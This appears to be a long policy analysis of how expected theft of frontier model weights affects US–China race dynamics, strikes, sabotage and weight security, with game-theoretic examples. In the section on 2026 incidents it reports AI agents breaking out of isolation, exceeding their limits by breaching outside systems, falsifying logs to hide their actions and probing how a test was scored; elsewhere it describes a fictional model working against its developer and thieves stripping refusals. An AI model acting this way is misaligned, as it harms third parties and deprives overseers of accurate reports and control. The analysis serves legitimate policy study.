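Investors may instead have doubted that a theft would happen, despite warnings. In 2024 Situational Awareness' *lock down the labs* cited the FBI director's claim that China's hacking operation was bigger than those of all other major nations combined. In 2025 *America's Superintelligence Project* judged that frontier laboratories' security fell far short of what they needed against high-priority state attacks. But a state that can steal a model may not think it worth the trouble. Lohn (2026), in *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, told a US congressional commission that China's motives for stealing AI had been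 limited until recently. He thinks they are growing because leading models now offer a tactical advantage, especially in cybersecurity. China also had no way to try Anthropic's Mythos, so it would have to steal the model to learn what it could do.

Investors could also have expected OpenAI to improve its security before it built AGI. They were paying for a system that did not exist yet, so OpenAI's security at the time of the funding round mattered less than its future security.

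If investors expected theft and invested anyway, expected theft does little to slow a race between companies, even if it makes a military lead less valuable to their government. If they doubted the theft would happen, the funding round is poor evidence of how people behave when they expect it. A better test would be whether investors put a large sum into a laboratory soon after a state was caught stealing that laboratory's best model.

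### Using a lead before it expires

Leader needs nine months with its new model to gain a decisive advantage. Without theft, Rival takes 12 months to catch up, so Leader can spend the other three on safety tests. If Leader expects theft to let Rival catch up in month 5, it has no spare time for those tests and must gain its advantage four months sooner or give up on it.

Suppose Leader values a decisive advantage at 100. A rushed programme has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding within five months, but it adds a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that Leader counts as a loss of 300. Rushing is therefore worth 50 − 30 = 20, while working carefully is worth nothing because theft will let Rival catch up first. Without theft, careful work would be worth 100 and Leader would have no reason to rush.

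Leader would not rush if its chance of success were below 30 per cent. The chance would probably be that low if Leader needed new weapons, which in the earlier breakdown take at least six months however fast the research goes. If it needed only a cyberattack that takes four months, it could finish before Rival caught up without rushing. The pressure to rush is greatest when the decisive lead is slightly longer than the effective lead and Leader could shorten the decisive lead by cutting tests.

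Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that short leads should make states more careful. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months, and Abiri sees no sense in giving up lasting safety for a temporary gain in speed. This is a good argument if a lead of a few months can't be decisive. It is less likely to persuade governments that believe a few months would be enough, and they are the most tempted to rush.

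Leader might also use its lead to make threats, even if the lead isn't decisive. In month 2, while Rival still has no equal model, Leader could demand that it accept inspections or limit its chips. If Rival expects to have an equal model by month 5, it has good reason to stall. Leader would therefore have to set a short deadline, which would leave both governments less time to settle the dispute peacefully.

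### Attacking the thief's chips

Leader can also make its lead last longer by making it harder for Rival to use the stolen model. In the base case, Rival frees enough chips to run 500 copies immediately and another 250 each month, so it reaches the 1,000 it needs in two months. If Leader destroyed half of Rival's chips, Rival would start with 250 copies, add 125 a month and take six months to reach 1,000. It would catch up in month 9 instead of month 5, just as Leader's advantage became decisive.

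Leader would gain much less from this attack if Rival could not steal the model, because its 12-month lead would be long enough. Expected theft may therefore reduce Rival's motive to attack while giving Leader one. This shift matters more because Burdette and Demelash think states are more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly than to prevent one. But Leader would be attacking a nuclear-armed state, and it has less dangerous ways to slow Rival, such as tighter export controls or better protection for the weights.

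Leader has these motives only if it expects the theft or discovers it. A theft that Leader never suspects can still reassure Rival. In that case, Leader would work at the careful pace of a state with a 12-month lead, although its actual lead would be five months. The original argument assumes that both states expect theft, but Rival's restraint depends only on Rival's expectation, and Leader's expectation creates the pressure to rush.

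### Seventeen months or five

A participant in an online debate about laboratory security described an example with two rivals, X and Y, which could be companies or countries. X has an AI agent that can automate 90 per cent of the tasks in AI research. At full speed, X would need four months to train a much better model and another four to train one that is basically superintelligent. Y obtains the agent's weights, and X knows it. Y has a fifth as many chips, so it would need 20 months for each step. Without the weights, Y would need about 18 months to build an agent as good as X's first one.

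On these central estimates, X reaches superintelligence in month 8, and Y reaches it in month 40 with the stolen weights or month 58 without them. X therefore gets there 32 months before Y despite the theft. But neither side knows the true numbers, and each knows less about the other's project than about its own. The table shows the range that each side thinks has an 80 per cent chance of containing the true figure.

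| Time for one step | Central estimate | X's range | Y's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| X's project | 4 months | 2 to 8 months | 1 to 16 months |
| Y's project, with stolen weights | 20 months | 5 to 80 months | 10 to 40 months |

In the scenario, X plans for a fast Y. At the low end of X's range, X can count on only five months before Y has superintelligence. Without the theft, X could add at least 12 months for Y to build its own first agent, for a total of at least 17 months.

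These totals count only one of Y's two steps. At five months each, the two steps take Y 10 months, so X's safe margin is 10 months with theft and 22 without it. If research speed is proportional to the chips used, this correction changes how much X can devote to safety.

| X's safe margin | Share of chips X needs to finish in time | Share left for safety |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months (author's figure, with theft) | More than it has | None |
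| 10 months (corrected, with theft) | 80% | 20% |
| 17 months (author's figure, without theft) | 47% | 53% |
| 22 months (corrected, without theft) | 36% | 64% |

With the author's figures, X cannot be confident of winning even at full speed, so it has a strong reason to abandon safety work. With the corrected figures, it can win while using a fifth of its chips for safety work. X loses 12 months to theft in both cases. It would also have to allow for the chance that its own steps take longer than four months.

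The author thinks both sides would see a Y victory as easily possible. That seems too strong, because Y wins only if X is unusually slow and Y unusually fast. If the two sides' speeds are independent and each range follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, both sides should put Y's chance at about 9 per cent. The chance is lower if a side's speed can vary between the two steps. But the author imagines leaders who think losing is only somewhat better than extinction, and such leaders might rush because of a 9 per cent risk of losing.

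In this scenario, the theft helps Y enough to frighten X but falls far short of capping X's lead. Y remains far behind on the model that matters, so it has little reason to feel safe either. The result depends heavily on how much extra chips speed up research. If research speed rose only with the square root of the number of chips, Y would need about nine months per step and would finish 10 months after X instead of 32.

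A longer margin would help only if X used it well. The author hopes that X would spend the time on safety and on negotiating with Y about verification and sharing power, particularly if the public knew what was happening. The author worries that X would try to seize power instead if it worked in secret.

Another participant argued that theft could slow a race by showing each side what the other has. Two equally matched countries might each think there is a 30 per cent chance that the other is well ahead, and invest more as a result. If each could see the other's models, neither would need to invest more. The objection is that stealing a model, unlike inspecting a rival's warheads, also gives the thief a tool for building the next one.

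Theft also gives only the thief information about its rival. *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026) describes a model of two firms whose research raises the risk of a disaster that would ruin both. If they can monitor each other precisely enough, both eventually stop, but each wants to stop only after confirming that the other has. Y's spies might be able to confirm that X has stopped, but X has no similar view of Y, so the theft gives X no assurance that it could safely slow down.

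### Theft followed by a lockdown

In the same debate, another participant described how a single theft could speed up a race. A laboratory with weak security builds a model that makes AI research about ten times faster. Its motives are mainly commercial, and the possibility of theft does little to discourage it. China steals the model immediately. The US government then secures the laboratory, so China can't steal later models, but China's research is now much faster too. To stay ahead, the United States races to build AI systems much smarter than people.

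The commercial motive in this scenario is one answer to Jordan's puzzle. Theft alarms the government when it happens, even though the prospect of it didn't discourage the project.

The lockdown also removes much of Rival's reassurance because, as in the earlier example of a single theft, Leader's lead on its second model is back to 12 months unless the stolen model speeds up Rival's research. Leader is more worried than before because it knows Rival has a powerful model to work with.

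The participant thinks strong security before the theft would have given the United States a larger lead, a better bargaining position and probably more time before anyone built AI far beyond human ability. The participant doubts that a laboratory without such security would pause to install it, especially if progress is fast, though some people expect it to. The participant would prefer the pause to come later, when the laboratory already had AI capable of transforming the economy and could use it during the delay.

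Someone who expects laboratories to remain vulnerable to states would reject the premise, because Rival could keep stealing each new model. The disagreement is partly about whether a government that discovered such a theft could secure its laboratories within months. If fifth-level security would take years to develop, as the earlier estimates suggest, a complete lockdown that quickly looks unlikely, but a partial one might end Rival's access.

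### The theft in AI 2027

AI 2027, a fictional scenario published in April 2025, follows a theft and its consequences month by month. In mid-2026 an American company, OpenBrain, leads the race, and a Chinese company, DeepCent, trails it by about six months. China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Its intelligence services think they can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would then improve its security. They must choose between stealing the current model, Agent-1, and waiting for a better one at the risk of losing the opportunity.

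In the scenario AI 2027, OpenBrain has Agent-2 in January 2027, which can triple the speed of its progress on algorithms, and keeps it internal. China steals the model in February. OpenBrain detects the theft and tells the White House, which adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team. The President authorises cyberattacks to sabotage the Chinese company DeepCent. The attacks do little damage because China has moved 40 per cent of its AI computing power to a site cut off from outside networks. The United States and China then reposition military forces around Taiwan.

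China got what it wanted through theft, without sabotaging OpenBrain, as the argument about theft would predict. But the United States retaliated, so the leader carried out the first attack after the theft.

By August DeepCent is running an improved version of Agent-2 and is only two months behind OpenBrain. American defence officials worry that a six-month lead might be enough to leave an opponent defenceless. If they are right, the cap condition holds, because the lead is four months shorter than that. Yet the White House tightens chip export controls and asks the Pentagon to plan strikes on Chinese data centres. It also considers taking other American companies' data centres and giving them to OpenBrain.

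China isn't reassured either, because it expects the gap to grow. It has 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power, while American companies together have 70 per cent. Its AI speeds up its research tenfold, while OpenBrain's speeds up research 25-fold. It has also lost its last spy in OpenBrain. Some officials want to try another theft, and others want action against Taiwan, which makes most of America's AI chips. China has an interest in an arms-control treaty, but its approaches to American diplomats produce no results.

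The short lead also affects safety. In September OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is working against the company, and asks to stop using it until they know more. The company's leaders hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is just two months behind, so a pause might give China the lead. With a six-month lead, the leaders would have had more room to agree, although they might still have refused.

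Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that in the scenario, theft keeps China near parity and an arms race follows. But the arms race begins before the theft, and the scenario's writers chose how each government would respond. They consider their forecasts beyond 2026 much less certain than their earlier ones, and in July 2025 they added a year and a half to their median estimate of when AI will outperform the best human programmers. The scenario shows how a capped lead could coexist with preparations for war, but not how likely that is.

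### Two Moonshots

RAND's exercises provide some evidence of how a leading state's advisers might react. In the Two Moonshots scenario, which had been run six times when Predd and colleagues described it, participants advise the US President. They first learn that China has launched a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold it considers AGI and asks the government for help.

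Participants who believed in a first-mover advantage called for a more aggressive response. Participants' views on that advantage also affected how seriously they considered measures that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity favoured slowing China's progress or speeding up America's, while those who gave more weight to safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China.

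Participants also wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether AGI would bring a *durable* advantage. The two predictions differ on what leaders would do if they expected theft to make the advantage short-lived. If participants learned that China had probably copied the company's model, some might conclude that there was no lead worth taking risks for. Others might conclude that the United States had only a few months to act. The exercises did not test this, and their participants were advisers in a simulation who would not have to live with the results. New runs could tell half the groups about a theft and compare how many recommended speeding up, negotiating or attacking.

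## Fears that theft does not calm: loss of control and misuse

So far, Rival has considered attacking Leader's project only because it fears that Leader will dominate it. A stolen model can reduce that fear. But Leader might lose control of its AI, or terrorists might get its models, and either could harm Rival however small Leader's lead is.

### A second danger in the calculation

Under MAIM, loss of control is one of two grounds for sabotage; the other is a rival's success. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the fear of losing control would extend beyond rivals, since even a state's allies would have good reason to be gravely concerned if it began an intelligence recursion. Allies have little fear of being dominated, so the prospect of stealing the model would hardly reassure them.

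Misuse occurs when an AI carries out a harmful request. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states, could use AI to engineer biological weapons or hack critical infrastructure. The leading state's own armed forces might also use its models recklessly, for instance by letting them start military operations without human approval.

Let m be the chance, in Rival's judgement, that Leader's project does catastrophic harm whoever is ahead. Rival counts this harm as a loss of 100, the same as domination, and treats the two dangers as separate, so their expected losses add up. If Rival waits, it expects to lose 100q + 100m, where q is still the chance that Leader gains a decisive lead. A strike costs 20 and has a 50 per cent chance of removing both dangers, so Rival's expected loss from striking is 20 + 50q + 50m. Striking is better when

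q + m > 0.4

If theft is certain, q is 0.1, and Rival still strikes when m is above 0.3. The table shows the threshold for m when theft is less certain.

| Chance of successful theft (t) | Chance of a decisive lead (q) | Rival strikes if m is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Expected theft still makes a strike less likely, because a Rival that is sure of stealing the model will tolerate more danger from Leader's project. But theft does not reduce m itself. A Rival with a 60 per cent chance of success would wait if it feared only domination, but strike if it also put m at 0.15.

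A government that put the chance of catastrophe at 30 per cent would be unusually pessimistic. The threshold is lower, though, if Rival thinks an AI that has escaped control would be worse than domination by Leader. If Rival counts the catastrophe as a loss of 300, it strikes when m is above 0.1. If it counts the loss as 1,000, an m of just over 0.03 is enough.

Sabotage also becomes worthwhile at a smaller m than a strike does. In the earlier example it cost Rival 3 and worked one time in five, so it is better than waiting when q + m is above 0.15. With theft certain, that means an m above 0.05. Sabotage remains better than a strike until m reaches about 0.47. A Rival that has stolen the model and puts m at 0.35 would therefore strike if its only other option were waiting, but would choose sabotage if it could.

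### How theft adds to the danger

After a theft, two projects run the same model, and the thief may run it less safely. Some of the developer's safeguards are separate programs that screen requests or monitor the model's agents, so a thief who copies the weights doesn't get them. The thief can also remove the model's trained refusals, as Banerjee noted.

The thief also lacks the developer's knowledge of the model's faults. Suppose Leader's testers have found that the model sometimes hides its mistakes during long tasks, and Leader's staff now check for this. Rival's engineers would have to discover the fault themselves, perhaps when something goes wrong. Because they must keep the theft secret, they can't ask outside experts to help find the fault.

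Suppose Leader's project has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and Rival's copy has a 10 per cent chance. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.145

or 14.5 per cent, almost three times the risk from Leader's project alone. The risks may not be independent, because both projects run a model with the same flaws. If Leader's project could fail only in circumstances where Rival's would fail as well, the total would be 10 per cent, still twice what it was before the theft.

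Rival would probably accept this extra danger. If theft is certain, q falls from 0.6 to 0.1, which reduces Rival's expected loss by 50, while a 10 per cent risk from its own copy adds only 10. The risk also doesn't make a strike on Leader more attractive, because a strike would not remove it.

Other countries bear the same added risk and gain less from the theft. Leader gains nothing and knows the model's faults, so it may rate the danger from Rival's copy higher than Rival does. If Leader would lose 20 by striking Rival's project, and the strike would work half the time, Leader would strike when it put the chance of catastrophe there above 40 per cent. This motive would add to its wish to protect its lead.

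Each copy is also another place from which the model can leak. If every holder had a 5 per cent chance each year of losing the weights to a terrorist group, the yearly chance of at least one loss would be 5 per cent with one holder, about 10 per cent with two and about 19 per cent with four. A thief might guard its copy better than this assumes, since a leak could reveal the original theft. But the copy still adds some risk, because the thief's spies, engineers and officials all know that it exists.

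Theft could make Rival less afraid in one way, by letting it examine the model. Suppose Rival is certain to steal the model and thinks m is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5. The average, 0.3, leaves it undecided between striking and waiting. If tests on the stolen copy showed which figure was right, Rival would wait if m were 0.1 and strike if it were 0.5, so the theft would be as likely to provoke an attack as to prevent one. Tests would also leave much unknown, because m depends on Leader's safeguards and its next model, and Rival can't learn about either from the stolen copy.

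### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents took part during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. METR, which investigated the attack, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not authorised, although the agents were supposed to be isolated. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

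Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). VOA reports that in the Medicare case, named after Australia's public health insurance scheme, the Australian government said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

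These incidents are good evidence that agents can exceed their limits without their developers intending it, and that the harm can cross borders. They are weaker evidence about m, the chance of a catastrophe. The Hugging Face and Anthropic breaches happened while developers were testing their models' hacking abilities, so the agents already had instructions to attack something. The falsified logs should worry a foreign government more, because a developer whose agents hide their actions may be slow to notice that it has lost control of them.

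No government seems to have responded by threatening or sabotaging a foreign AI project. Australia comes closest to Rival's position, since a foreign company's agent entered one of its government systems. But Australia is an American ally and the damage was far from catastrophic, so its restraint is weak evidence of what a hostile state would do after a much worse accident.

The strongest reaction between rivals was to a model's abilities. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites officials who said that shared alarm in Beijing and Washington over Anthropic's Mythos had prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel before President Trump's visit to China in May. People in industry and government saw Mythos as an unprecedented cyberweapon. Their fear was at least as much about what Anthropic, its customers or the American government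 might do with the model as about its escape.

In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, called Chinese models "dangerous" and said attackers were using them in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thought the best defence was for American laboratories to keep their technological lead. Competing harder in response to misuse could raise China's fear of domination.

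There is some evidence that Beijing has put m low. At talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, according to four people who attended. If Chinese leaders still thought this way, loss of control would add little to their reasons for a strike, and the argument about theft would depend on their fear of domination. But the delegation may have played down a worry that its government takes seriously in private, and the talks took place before the agents' break-ins of 2026.

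### Whether an attack would reduce the danger

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND researcher Mazarr accepts that misuse and loss of control could seriously endanger both the United States and China, but doubts that attacking each other's AI projects would help. He expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly through many small steps, with a growing number of separate dangers along the way, and expects few of the deliberate misuses to come from another great power. He also argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, so a successful strike on one project would leave others running.

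In the example, this means a strike may be worse at preventing a catastrophe than at preventing domination. Suppose it still has a 50 per cent chance of stopping Leader's decisive lead but removes only a tenth of the danger m. Rival's expected loss from striking is then 20 + 50q + 90m, and striking is better than waiting when

50q + 10m > 20

If theft is certain, 50q is 5, and 10m is at most 10 because m is a probability. Rival therefore never strikes, however much it fears an accident.

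A strike could also cause the accident it was meant to prevent. An attack might disable the systems that watch Leader's agents while copies of the model kept running elsewhere. Leader's staff might skip safety checks to restart quickly, or give the AI more freedom to defend the network. Covert sabotage might corrupt a training run and produce a model with faults that nobody has looked for. If a strike itself had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, it would add 10 to Rival's expected loss. With theft certain, Rival would then strike only if m were above 0.5, instead of 0.3.

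Attacking Leader would do even less to stop terrorists who already have the model. Destroying Leader's data centres would not remove the terrorists' copy, and Leader might spread its remaining copies across more sites to protect them, which would make further leaks more likely.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks, but they think this danger comes from racing to build superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They also think the threat of sabotage can help even if nobody carries it out, because a state that knew its rivals might sabotage an intelligence recursion might choose a less risky method of development. If the threat persuaded Leader to keep people in charge of its research, and Rival lowered m from 0.35 to 0.15 as a result, a Rival that was certain to steal the model would no longer want to strike. But Rival would have to be able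 to see that Leader had changed its methods, which is much harder than seeing that a data centre exists.

Mazarr proposes that the two countries formally commit not to attack each other's AI programmes and coordinate on dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. He also wants the United States to invest heavily in resilience, including disaster recovery and better protection for critical infrastructure. He admits that promises alone would not remove the two countries' mistrust. In the example, resilience would reduce the loss from a catastrophe, so Rival could tolerate a larger m without attacking.

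### The US–China incident channel

Shared fear has produced some diplomacy. After the failed talks in Switzerland, the United States and China agreed in Peru in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally saw American proposals to limit a capability as a trap. The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until Mythos appeared.

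The United States and China held their first AI dialogue under Trump in September 2026, as part of trade negotiations. 秦 (2026), in *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, reports the Chinese commerce ministry's 24 September announcement of the dialogue. Two days later Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the governments had agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

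The agreed channel had no starting date, and the governments had not said which incidents would justify using it or what information they would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). On 10 November Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

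Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Such a rule would address one kind of reckless use, but it appeared in no written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, though The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough.

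The governments scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but it is unclear whether it took place. On 24 November, Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. A common standard for this could lower m directly, whereas an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong. But Trump opposes what he calls "globalist regulation" of the technology, so agreement on binding rules looks unlikely. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

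Analysts told VOA how a working channel might operate. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, thought one likely trigger for using it would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

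A channel between Leader and Rival could keep Rival from mistaking an accident for an attack, but only if Rival believed Leader's messages. Suppose Rival finds one of Leader's agents in a hospital network and thinks an accident and a deliberate attack are equally likely. If Leader only then calls it an accident, Rival learns almost nothing, because an attacker would say the same. A warning sent before Rival noticed the agent would be more convincing, because Leader would be less likely to send one if it were attacking. If Leader would send such a warning in 60 per cent of accidents but only 10 per cent of attacks, receiving one would raise Rival's estimate of the probability of an accident from 50 to about 86 per cent.

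The Hugging Face attack suggests that developers may not find out soon enough to give such a warning. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company found only on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible. A government that relied on OpenAI for information could not have warned anyone before Hugging Face knew of the attack.

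Theft would further complicate the channel. If Rival's stolen copy of Leader's model escaped control, Rival could not fully explain the accident without admitting the theft. It might delay the warning or leave out which model was involved, even though Leader's engineers would know that model's faults best. Leader would face a tradeoff too, because a detailed warning about a flaw in its own model could help a thief make its copy both safer and more effective.

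## What the argument implies for guarding model weights

If expected theft makes Rival less likely to strike, Leader might seem to have a reason to guard its weights less carefully. Few people argue this. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the milder claim that better security may encourage states to race. It calls this a plausible drawback but does not argue that better security does more harm than good.

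Weak security might help by shortening Leader's lead and by letting Rival see how far Leader has got. Jordan's argument that easy theft makes winning less valuable relies only on the shorter lead. Letting Rival see Leader's progress doesn't require weak security, because a government could show a rival its progress and still keep the weights to itself.

### Seeing a rival's model without having it

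One participant in the online debate about laboratory security made the strongest case for visibility, arguing that theft could slow a race by showing each side what the other has. They expected a race to get worse if a country feared that its competitor had a pivotal model and could not steal it to check. The best equilibrium, in their view, would probably be one in which the major nations could access each other's models. They thought this visibility mattered more than the shorter lead, but did not know whether better security would speed up a race or slow it down.

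Suppose Rival can neither steal nor examine Leader's new model. Rival thinks the model is equally likely to be ordinary, with a 0.2 chance of giving Leader a decisive lead, or a breakthrough, with a 0.8 chance. The average is 0.5, which is above Rival's threshold of 0.4, so Rival strikes. If Rival could examine the model without copying it, it would strike only after a breakthrough, and the chance of a strike would fall by half.

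Seeing the model clearly can also lead Rival to attack. If the two figures were 0.1 and 0.6, the average would be 0.35, and Rival would wait if it could not see the model. If it could, it would strike in the half of cases where the figure was 0.6. Rendall and colleagues think states might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's leading AIs were evidently improving themselves rapidly.

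Rival can learn about Leader's progress in several ways, and most of them do little to shorten Leader's lead.

| What Rival gets | Effect on Leader's lead | What Rival learns |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the weights | Shortens it if Rival has enough chips | What that model can do |
| Answers from the model | Shortens it somewhat through distillation | What Leader lets outsiders see |
| Leader's internal test results | Little | How good Leader's models are, if the results are genuine |
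| Satellite images of data centres | None | Roughly how much computing power Leader has |

Leader could therefore protect its weights and still leave some of its progress visible. In the earlier example, a limit of 5 gigabytes a day on outgoing data meant that a thief needed 400 days to copy a two-terabyte model. Under the same limit, a spy could send out a 10-megabyte file of test results in about three minutes.

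*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by Barnett and Scher (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines a similar compromise in a world where states hold back each other's AI by threatening sabotage, as under MAIM. Such deterrence would largely require security strong enough to keep models from terrorists and other non-state groups, but weak enough for states to see and sabotage each other's projects. Barnett and Scher leave open whether laboratories' security will fall in that range, and they prefer an international halt to the most dangerous AI development.

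On RAND's scale, third-level security comes closest, because it should stop criminal groups but not states. That would let a rival state watch, but it would also let it steal the weights. Leader would need to guard the weights much more closely than its other files, and a spy with access to test results might still reach something more valuable.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives further reasons to doubt that spying would keep the peace. A government might see a rival buy chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a dash to superintelligence, or it might miss a new model design that needs fewer chips. Governments may also plant false information. The article notes that spying to monitor a rival's progress is hard to tell apart from spying to steal its secrets and overtake it, so Leader could treat a spy who only wanted reassurance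 as a thief.

Weak security may also give China a better view of American models than the United States gets of Chinese ones. According to the article, American laboratories are easier to infiltrate because leading Chinese companies have close ties to their government and China places fewer limits on domestic counterintelligence. China's published models make up for some of this gap, but they reveal nothing about the models its companies keep internal. If the United States relaxed its security to reassure China, it would not gain a similar view in return.

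### The case for strong security

A security weakness that lets Rival steal the weights can let other states steal them too. Suppose Rival has a 60 per cent chance of stealing the weights and four other states each have a 10 per cent chance. If their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of the four succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent. Those states may not affect the balance between Leader and Rival, in which case their copies would add danger without capping anyone's lead.

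People in the online debate disagreed about how much harm small groups could do with a stolen model. The participant who favoured mutual access thought a small group would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on computing power to do anything dangerous, and could hardly do so in secret. Another replied that a group designing a biological weapon would need the model only until it had the recipe. The earlier estimate that about 14 chips can hold a trillion-parameter model supports this reply as far as hardware goes, but it does not show that a group could turn the recipe into a weapon.

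In *Why Security Comes First*, Brundage argues that security has to come before other kinds of control: "You can't govern a technology if it won't sit in one place". A government cannot ensure careful testing if it does not know who holds the model, and developers cannot keep a system under control if outsiders can tamper with it. Likewise, if Leader and Rival agreed to slow down together, their agreement would not bind a third state with a stolen copy.

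Strong security also gives Leader time for safety work. In the earlier example of two competitors, X and Y, theft cut the margin X could count on by 12 months.

Secure weights would also strengthen Leader's bargaining position. If Rival can steal the model anyway, Leader can't trade access to it for inspections or limits on Rival's chips. With secure weights, Leader could make that offer, and Rival would have a reason to accept. A government that values the calming effect of a shared model could therefore share it by agreement and set conditions, which it can't do if the model is stolen.

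Brundage adds that companies have too little reason to pay for this security themselves. A company may never discover a theft, the public may never hear of it, and most of the harm may fall on other people. The argument about theft implies that a change in a company's security might also affect whether a foreign government attacks, and companies are unlikely to consider that effect.

### When the door is closing

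Most of this dispute compares a world with weak security to one with strong security, but a government that wants strong security must also get through the transition, which has its own dangers. One participant in the debate said the question was when, not whether, laboratories would have extreme security.

Suppose Rival thinks it has a 0.6 chance of stealing Leader's next model. With Rival's earlier estimates, Leader's chance of a decisive lead is 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Rival expects to lose 30 by waiting and 35 by striking, so it waits. Leader then improves its security against theft and changes nothing else, and Rival cuts its estimate of successful theft to 0.2. Leader's chance of a decisive lead rises to 0.5, above the strike threshold of 0.4. Rival now expects to lose 50 by waiting and 45 by striking, so it strikes.

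Better security could go well beyond this. The same participant defined security that keeps out states as an 80 to 90 per cent chance of withstanding a top-priority Chinese effort for two years. At 80 per cent, with the same risk every month, Rival would have only about a 5 per cent chance of stealing the weights within six months, and would put the chance of a decisive lead at about 0.57. Another participant thought nobody could meet that standard.

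Sabotage complicates the example. If it costs Rival 3 and has a one-in-five chance of success, it is Rival's best choice both before and after the hardening, with expected losses of 27 and 43. But measures that keep out thieves also keep out saboteurs. If hardening halves the chance that sabotage works, Rival expects to lose 48 by sabotaging the project and 45 by striking it. The hardening has then made the milder options worse for Rival than a strike, which is the most dangerous option.

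Rival may also act before the change takes effect. Banerjee points out that laboratories would probably tighten security after a theft, so a thief might have only one chance, though he would not be surprised if it had many. A planned tightening of security also limits the thief's chances. Rival has a reason to use its spies cautiously while it expects their access to last. If it knows the access will end in March, it has little to lose by copying everything in February or using the access for sabotage.

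An early theft may be the mildest of these reactions. In the example, it gives Rival Leader's present model, not the new one Rival fears. A strike is harder to put off, because it works best before Leader has finished the new model and spread copies of it. If Leader's tighter security and new model are both due in six months, Rival may conclude that it must strike before then or not at all.

As before, these results depend on how much Rival would lose from the strike itself. If that loss were 30 instead of 20, Rival would expect to lose 55 by striking after the hardening and 50 by waiting, so it would wait. A government that is confident its rival thinks a strike is likely to lead to nuclear war can worry less about provoking a strike, but it should still expect more theft and sabotage until the hardening is finished.

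### Putting everything behind one wall

Katzke and Futerman argue that extreme security would also probably require a state to concentrate its AI development, which would make the project easier to destroy in a single military attack. They add that isolated networks and intense surveillance would be expensive and might deter talented researchers. They also note that no security is perfect, since even the Manhattan Project leaked secrets to the Soviet Union.

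Suppose moving the project to one site raises the chance that a strike works from 50 to 70 per cent. The table compares striking with waiting and leaves out sabotage.

| What Leader does | Chance of successful theft | Chance of a decisive lead | Loss if Rival waits | Loss if it strikes | Rival's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.6 | 0.3 | 30 | 35 | Wait |
| Hardens several sites | 0.2 | 0.5 | 50 | 45 | Strike |
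| Centralises without hardening | 0.6 | 0.3 | 30 | 29 | Strike |
| Centralises and hardens | 0.2 | 0.5 | 50 | 35 | Strike |

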